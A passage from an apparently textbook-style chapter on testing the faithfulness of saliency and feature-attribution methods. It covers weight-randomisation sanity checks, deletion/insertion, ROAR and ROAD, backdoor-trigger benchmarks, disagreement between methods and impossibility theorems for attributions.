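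For the second test, they trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the training labels shuffled. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Their weights therefore came from real training but held no information about how images relate to their true labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map couldn't be explaining the diagnosis.

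Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. They computed the Spearman correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and HOG, which compares the directions of their edges. As a check, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

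Gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, although on Inception v3 Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as that of the methods that failed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed on any network. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights. One would expect this from the proof that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image. Shuffling the labels changed guided backpropagation's maps, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

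When integrated gradients and gradient times input were applied to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the division into evidence for and against the class had become meaningless. Someone who saw only the absolute values could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

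### Edge detectors and the input's outline

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that a person would expect to matter, so this resemblance makes even an uninformative map look plausible.

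Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this effect to convolution, using a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. There, a pixel's gradient depends only on the filter and on which nearby units are active. If a row of pixels has values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the filter adds -1 times one pixel to 0.5 times the next, only the unit that straddles the step is active. The gradient is therefore -1 and 0.5 at the two pixels beside the edge and 0 elsewhere. Other filters may give the bright and dark areas different gradients, but the edge still shows. They suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks.

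Multiplying by the input preserves an outline because gradient times input is 0 wherever a pixel is 0, in every network. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives 0 at every black pixel.

An earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. In a note about the paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and that these shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between explanations. Two lists of otherwise random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero, and about 0.98 if the same 80% are.

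When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, and stayed there. Multiplying one digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives maps that correlate at 0.424 on average, so the image accounts for the remaining similarity. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. The larger 2018 paper discussed these concerns and also reported signed correlations.

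The outline would appear for any network, so it isn't evidence about this one. It isn't an error in integrated gradients, though, since a pixel that equals its baseline can't have contributed to the change in output.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication. On Inception v3, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between maps made before and after randomisation. On a BERT model that classified the sentiment of sentences, randomisation changed the attributions almost completely in both versions. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and its score is the sum of their attributions. Positive and negative attributions largely cancel in that sum, so the scores don't preserve an outline of the input. A method's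 failure on photographs therefore doesn't show that it will fail on text.

### Tasks on which a random network looks right

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct saliency map for a trained network should highlight that digit. The map for a random network that responds to any bright stroke will highlight it too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the two maps can therefore match even when the saliency method is sound. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld correct for this by comparing trained and random networks over several tasks in which the same image could appear.

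They designed tasks on which the right answer should look different from a random network's map:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation's maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random one, even on intact digits.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
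- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of five classes. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both pictures.

Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on all of these. The evidence is mostly example pictures from tasks designed to produce a difference, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It is less useful to someone with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where the method still gives nearly the same map for trained and random networks. It also does not show that the method explains a class score. A network trained to ignore baboons may have stopped responding to them, and then a method that recovers whatever activates the network would leave them out.

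Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods pass it when the task is suitable.

### What survives random upper layers

Even a perfect explanation can stay the same when some weights change. At the input (1, 0.5), for example, the two-input network's gradient is correctly (0, 0) whatever random number replaces the output weight, because the hidden unit is off.

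Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, in large networks, if the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, no upper layers, trained or random, can make the output depend on it. They computed LRP maps before and after randomising everything above layer 12 of VGG-16. In both cases, the outline of a fish stood out, while a lake surface and a stretch of grass were irrelevant.

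A network's architecture can also help preserve its output when weights are randomised. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations past a group of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. The part of the LRP map that came through the random weights changed a great deal, while the part that came through the skip connection hardly changed. Because the network still behaved much as before, a faithful map should have looked similar too.

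Their third argument is that regions that strongly activate the last trained layer tend to dominate the output and the map, regardless of the layers above. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

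This third argument may not be the main reason why some maps stay the same. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* compares maps propagated back from only the strongest tenth of a layer's activations with maps from only the weakest tenth of those above zero. For the upper layers, the two were almost identical. Deleting most of the upper weights, instead of randomising them, removed much of the maps' content. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to some changes in the weights, even though it is insensitive to randomising the upper ones.

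### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance of the two patches + C) / (variance of the first + variance of the second + C),

where C is a small constant. If two maps vary independently, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do worse on these tests but better than gradients when researchers blur the highlighted regions and watch the prediction (a kind of test that the next chapter covers). Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can answer yes or no to whether a map depends on the weights, but shouldn't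 rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One revision applies SmoothGrad's averaging to every method's maps, with 50 noisy copies, before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. It narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. The other revision makes no direct comparison between maps. It sorts the attribution values into bins, measures how evenly they spread with the entropy H = -(sum of p × ln p), where p is the share of values in a bin, and computes

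(H with random weights - H with trained weights) / H with trained weights.

If the values fill two bins equally before randomisation and four equally afterwards, the entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.39 and the score is 1. The assumption is that a random network should have a more disordered explanation. This is plausible, but it differs from the original requirement, since a map could change completely and keep the same entropy.

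On the entropy test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every network, and some did slightly worse than random attributions in certain settings. Yet every method changed at least a little, so all of them passed if the test is treated as pass or fail. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the two revisions between 0.53 and 0.74, a modest improvement.

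The result also depends on the network being explained. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three networks that find and label objects. They then scored by eye, out of 7, how much the maps changed in 15 images.

| Object detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
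| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the structural similarity index (SSIM).

Recent papers still run the test, but their results can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared SplitLRP maps from before and after. Spearman correlation was about 1.00 and HOG similarity about 0.99, which would suggest that the maps had barely changed, but SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the two shared only 10.9% of their most important patches, close to the 10% expected by chance.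 Cosine similarity is a poor guide for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) rank their two features in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Some test designs avoid part of these problems. *Playing the network backward* randomises every layer before comparing maps and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, uses five sets of random weights and compares both the trained and random explanations with the input. This can show how much of the similarity between the explanations comes from the input, a problem Sundararajan and Taly had identified. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well on this test.

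### Passing and failing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the test well beyond saliency maps. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. Similarly, a simple probe can extract some information about the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT model with random weights. The paper recommends running every analysis on randomised networks as well and accepting a finding only if the trained network's result stands out, a requirement it calls "a low bar".

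Failing the test counts against a method only if the randomisation changed how the network responds to the image, and if the task and the similarity measure could have revealed a difference. By this standard, guided backpropagation's failure on the X-ray network is strong evidence against it. All the weights were random, so no trained layer could have preserved the map, and a radiologist could not have used it to find out what the network had learned about bones.

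Passing the tests proves much less than failing them, because a method that passes can still be uninformative. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, since it would produce a new map for every network, but its maps would explain nothing. The plain gradient of the two-input network at (1, 0.5) also passes, even though it fails in flat regions, because it changes from (0, 0) to (-0.5, 0.3) if the hidden weights become 0.5 and -0.3.

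## Testing whether attributions match the model's behaviour

A map that changes with the weights will pass a randomisation test but can still highlight the wrong pixels. To check whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model, researchers usually remove the parts of an input that the map ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, the change should be large. As with occlusion, the result also depends on what replaces the removed parts.

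### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a widely used pair of tests. Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, such as black, and record the probability of the class.
3. Repeat with the next pixels until none are left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve. A lower area is better.

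Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better.

In the two-input network at (1, 0.5), with removed inputs set to 0, deleting x1 first takes the output from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, an area of 0.5. Deleting x2 first gives 1, 1 and 0, an area of 0.75. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion divide the credit differently, but they all rank x1 first and so get the same score, because deletion depends only on the order. The input gradient is (0, 0), so it doesn't rank the inputs.

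An unfaithful map can score well on the deletion test if blacking out its top pixels merely makes the image look strange. In the insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can classify an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which avoids such sharp edges. They kept the constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network, AHA, to do well on both tests. They ranked whole regions during training, because a network that ranked single pixels could have learned to score well by exploiting quirks of the classifier.

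The two tests also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion starts from the original image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts far from it, where a spread-out map restores more useful context. In an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, finer maps did better on deletion and coarser ones did better on insertion. Changing only a method's resolution can therefore change its ranking.

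A method can also score well partly because it resembles the test. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside these measures, darkens random parts of a photograph thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. On ResNet-50 it scored better than Grad-CAM on both measures, with a deletion score of 0.108 compared with 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.727 compared with 0.677. Some of that lead may be because RISE and the tests both use partly hidden images.

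### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information.

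Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), takes this into account:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

The table shows the average accuracy of five networks on ImageNet images with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad computes the variance of the noisy gradients.

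| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, and they also did worse at this level of removal on bird and food photographs. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better.

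The result is weaker evidence against the basic methods than it seems, because the rankings used signed values, which put pixels with strongly negative gradients last, as though they mattered least. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't explain why the last two methods did so much better, though. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

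Removing scattered pixels does little damage, since the remaining pixels still show the object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this on photographs of 200 bird species by removing half of each image, without using any information about a network to choose which half. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were chosen individually at random, but 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle.

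They then blurred existing maps, which improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, although some of the differences were small. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. An unfaithful map can thus score well on ROAR by being blurry. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed that paper's own method on ROAR, but smoothing the method's maps made the scores similar.

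ROAR can also give a faithful map a bad score, because it tests new networks instead of the one being explained. In the earlier example, a model uses x1 and ignores its exact copy, x2. A faithful map ranks x1 first, but when ROAR removes x1, a new network learns to use x2 and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend testing several levels of removal, because a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal when the last copy has gone.

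Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data raises a further doubt about ROAR. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and they deliberately ranked these four last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held up until the other 12 features had been removed, which they count as a success for ROAR. But those 12 features shared noise with the informative four, so the original model could use them to cancel that noise, like the suppressor in the first chapter. The early fall may have correctly shown that the model relied on them. ROAR measures the information about the label left in the data, which can differ from the information a particular network uses.

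### Filling in the gaps

The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map marks as important leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. They found the same problem on CIFAR-10, where a network given only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given full images.

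They replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours to make the removal hard to detect. The four neighbours that share a side each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, their values become unknowns in a system of linear equations. They then add a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the averages.

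To see whether this made results more consistent, they ranked eight attribution methods in different versions of the test and correlated the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | In-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important pixels removed first, with retraining | -0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important pixels removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
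| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a constant colour, the method that ranked best in one version of the test could rank worst in another. With in-filling, retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it. The resulting test, remove and debias (ROAD), took about 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

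ROAD's results can be consistent and still be wrong. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so in-filling restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly. If a network relied on a few scattered pixels, a faithful map would highlight them, but ROAD would remove little of their information. Blurry maps avoid this problem because they highlight whole areas, which are harder to restore. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the maps improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

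### Planting the answer in advance

All these tests lack a known correct answer. Some researchers create one by training a network to rely on something they have chosen. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues retrain a network to predict a particular class whenever a trigger pattern appears. They compute maps for images that contain the trigger, then replace the highest-ranked pixels with those of the same image without it, which avoids leaving blank holes. If a map is faithful, a few replacements should undo the trigger's effect.

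Earlier benchmarks used computer-generated scenes in which the relevant object was known. Yang and colleagues point out that objects in one of them, CLEVR-XAI, cast shadows. A network may use the shadow, and a faithful map would then score lower for highlighting something outside the object. Triggers have a similar weakness. A network might learn to respond to only one corner of a pattern, and a faithful map that highlights just that corner would look incomplete. An unfaithful method can also score well, since an edge detector would find a high-contrast trigger without using the network at all. Success with a small, distinct pattern may not carry over to evidence spread across a whole image.

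Schinagl and colleagues planted a cue to test AHA, which they had trained to explain a vision transformer. They added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and trained the transformer further until it recognised all the sunglasses images that had the circle. AHA's first maps for the retrained transformer were plausible but missed this shortcut, highlighting ordinary features of sunglasses instead. After a few steps of adjustment to the retrained transformer, the maps shifted to the circle.

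### A breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much the design of a removal test affects its result. Their model was a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and kept 116 for testing. The model classified 57% of the test scans correctly and did best at recognising malignant cases.

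They compared seven kinds of map, varying how they removed patches, whether the map was specific to a class, whether they deleted or inserted patches, and whether they scored the whole curve or only its first 30%. They tried four ways of removing patches. Two filled the patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of real scans, and a third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the chosen patches, so they need no replacement.

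The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) for some of the class-specific maps. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients, but only the first follows them through all the layers.

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
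| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Every method in the table clearly beat a random ranking when the test used attention masking, but with black patches the test could barely distinguish any method from random, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The scores are averages over three classes, so a model that gave the same answer for every damaged scan would score 0.33 regardless of the map. The black patches probably brought the model close to doing this. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it leaves the other patches unchanged and adds no artificial values.

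They also emphasise that the top two methods swapped ranks depending on the replacement, but this is weaker evidence because the differences were at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals also overlapped in the other two comparisons, where Gradient Attention Rollout led on the first 30% of the deletion curve and Grad-CAM led on insertion.

The choice of class made a larger difference. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, which puts them at a disadvantage against maps made for one class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Gradient Attention Rollout's worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as ordinary attention rollout's 0.413. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients in place of a ReLU, which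 may explain part of the change.

Poolpol and colleagues also warn that results can depend on patch size and on whether one tracks the predicted class or the true one, but they did not vary either in their experiments. The choice of class could matter a good deal, because the model misclassifies 43% of its scans.

The methods' scores differed widely, but looking at the maps would not have revealed this. In the malignant example shown, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion.

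### One vision transformer, three protocols

Grad-CAM was among the best methods in the MRI study but came last in Schinagl and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/16 (see the chapter on class activation maps). The results don't conflict, because the networks, images and procedures all differed. Even on ViT-B/16 alone, the ranking depends on the protocol. The first two columns below show insertion minus deletion. Column one uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averages over black, grey and blurred replacements. Column two uses 5,000 images that the network classified with high confidence, with black for deletion and blur for insertion. Column three shows the equivalent difference for ROAD on the same 5,000 images. Higher is better in all three columns.

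| Method | All images | 5,000 images | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.496 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 0.518 | not reported |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 0.543 |

TIS, which removes groups of tokens and observes the effect, ranked first in the first column and third in the second. ViT-CX, which also masks patches, ranked above integrated gradients in the first column but below Grad-CAM in the second. MDA searches for the patch order that scores best on these measures, yet it overtook TIS only in the second column, which follows MDA's own protocol. AHA was also trained on deletion and insertion, but it still came first on ROAD, which it was not trained on. The ROAD result is better evidence for AHA than the first two columns, though ROAD is also a removal test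 and shares some of their biases.

Schinagl and colleagues also repeated the first comparison using the true class instead of the predicted one, which made little difference. For the predicted class, AHA's deletion score was 0.138 and TIS's was 0.142. For the true class, the scores were 0.128 and 0.132, respectively.

### When methods disagree

Someone explaining a single prediction usually has no such benchmark, only several methods that give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with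 what sign.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that hold the same position in both. If one explanation lists age, prior offences and sex, and another lists prior offences, age and sex, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

They compared six methods on several models and kinds of data:

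- For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- For photographs that they had divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- For single pixels in photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The clearest pattern came from a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected, since the first pair measures the effect of a small change and the second measures each feature's contribution. As in the earlier investment example, these two measures can rank features in opposite orders. The same split appeared for logistic regression, whose weights can be read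 directly, so the complexity of neural networks can't be the whole cause.

Differences in the questions that methods answer explain only part of their disagreement. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit an additive model to altered inputs, yet on the news sentences LIME's rankings correlated with those of other methods at 0.4 to 0.6 and Kernel SHAP's at only 0.2 to 0.4. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for logistic regression, or stronger. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. If two methods answer the same question with the same baseline but disagree, at least one is wrong. Otherwise, the user first has to decide which question to ask.

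### Maps that change too easily

A slight change to an input should not change its explanation if the output stays the same. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) call this requirement continuity in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, and found that the training loss affects it. Networks trained to place images of the same class close together in an internal space tended to have more stable and more faithful Grad-CAM maps than networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

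Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that someone can alter a map almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction. A reassuring map is therefore weak evidence if it comes from someone with an interest in the result.

Instability doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, though. In the two-input network, the gradient is (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.49) and (0, 0) at (0.5, 0.51), although the output changes only from 0.99 to 1. Both gradients are correct, because the network's slope changes between the two points. The integrated gradients attributions change only slightly, from (0.5, 0.49) to about (0.495, 0.505), but this reverses the ranking of the two inputs.

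## What attributions provably cannot reveal

For the two-input network at (1, 0.5), SHAP with the baseline (0, 0) gives x1 a score of 0.75. The score correctly measures the effect of switching x1 from 0 to 1, but a reader could easily and wrongly infer that lowering x1 a little would lower the output. The output stays at 1 until x1 falls below 0.5. People often want attributions for this kind of inference. A refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

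*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a whole family of methods, it can be wrong at any input to infer from a near-zero attribution that a feature has no effect. The paper cites as an example a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival results.

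### One score, many behaviours

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties.

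If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The model's behaviour near the input does not affect it. The table shows four such models, each made of straight lines between the listed points, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Behaviour near 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
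|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rising | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | -4 |

The first three models have the same attribution despite behaving differently near the input, while the last has a different attribution from the first even though the two are identical there. The general proof uses the same construction, with any chosen behaviour within a small interval around the feature's value and a straight line attached outside it. Changing the line's slope can give the attribution any chosen value. Linearity extends the result to models with more features.

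The proof needs two assumptions. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the interval in question, since otherwise changing the model outside the interval would not affect the attribution. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that isn't nearly black. Second, the user must be unable to rule out the altered models in advance. This holds if the user knows only that the model is a ReLU network of reasonable size, because the altered models are piecewise linear and such networks can represent them exactly.

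Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and has some rule for deciding this from the attributions. Let specificity be the probability of answering "rising" for a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of answering "falling" for a falling one, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

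Someone who ignores the model and answers "falling" with probability h has a specificity of 1 - h and a sensitivity of h, which add up to 1. No rule based on the attributions can achieve a higher sum, because some rising model and some falling model have the same attributions, and the rule must answer "falling" with the same probability for both. The same argument applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as flat and changing.

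### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about worst cases doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. They used five tabular datasets (wines, credit applications, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained their outputs on 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 of these altered copies. For images, they did this with ten randomly chosen pixels.

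One task was to use the sign and size of a feature's attribution to decide whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other was to decide from the size alone whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses small random noise did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

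These results are good evidence that the theorem matters in practice. The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones because a single pixel rarely matters much to a classifier, and they don't show whether a map found the right region. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that gradients worked better on tabular data because the networks there had learned simpler functions.

### Small changes and direct queries

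The plain gradient has no baseline, so altering a model far from the input doesn't affect the gradient at that input. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore argue that the gradient can succeed where SHAP and integrated gradients fail, provided the change to the feature is small enough.

How small the change must be depends on the model. At (0.6, 0.5), the two-input network's gradient is (0, 0), and lowering x1 by 0.05 has no effect, but lowering it by 0.2 lowers the output by 0.1. In the formal statement, a single distance works for every model in the class, but in the proof the distance depends on the model. No single distance works for all differentiable models, because a function can be flat at the input and steep right beside it. Günther and colleagues found gradients uninformative for the same reason.

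As before, the argument works if there is a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If the limit is 1 per unit of distance and a feature moves by up to 0.05, the gradient is enough to distinguish a model whose output moves by at most 0.0025 from one whose output moves by more than 0.005. But the user has to know the limit and can't learn it from the gradient.

Anyone who can run the model can more simply change the input and see what happens to the output. The two-input network outputs 1 with x1 at both 0.9 and 1.1. A few runs could miss a narrow spike, so a guarantee again needs a limit, this time on how fast the output changes. If the output can't change by more than the input does, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05 after five random runs. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, exceeding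 90% takes about 20,000 runs, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of features. Knowing the same limit wouldn't provide a guarantee for SHAP or integrated gradients, because the altered models in the proof can obey it too.

### How far the theorem reaches

Bilodeau and colleagues also asked how often an attribution has the wrong sign, using the simple models a·xⁿ - x. They drew a from a standard normal distribution and explained the output at x = 1. They conclude that any complete and linear method gives the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for baselines on which xⁿ averages between one half and 1.

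When n = 2 and the baseline is -0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, a model with a = 1 has a rising output at x = 1 but an attribution of -0.64, because the output there is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.64. With this baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for about 31% of the models. However, the published calculation omits the average value of the baseline, so it holds only if that average is zero. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated condition, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models, so the average result depends heavily on the baseline.

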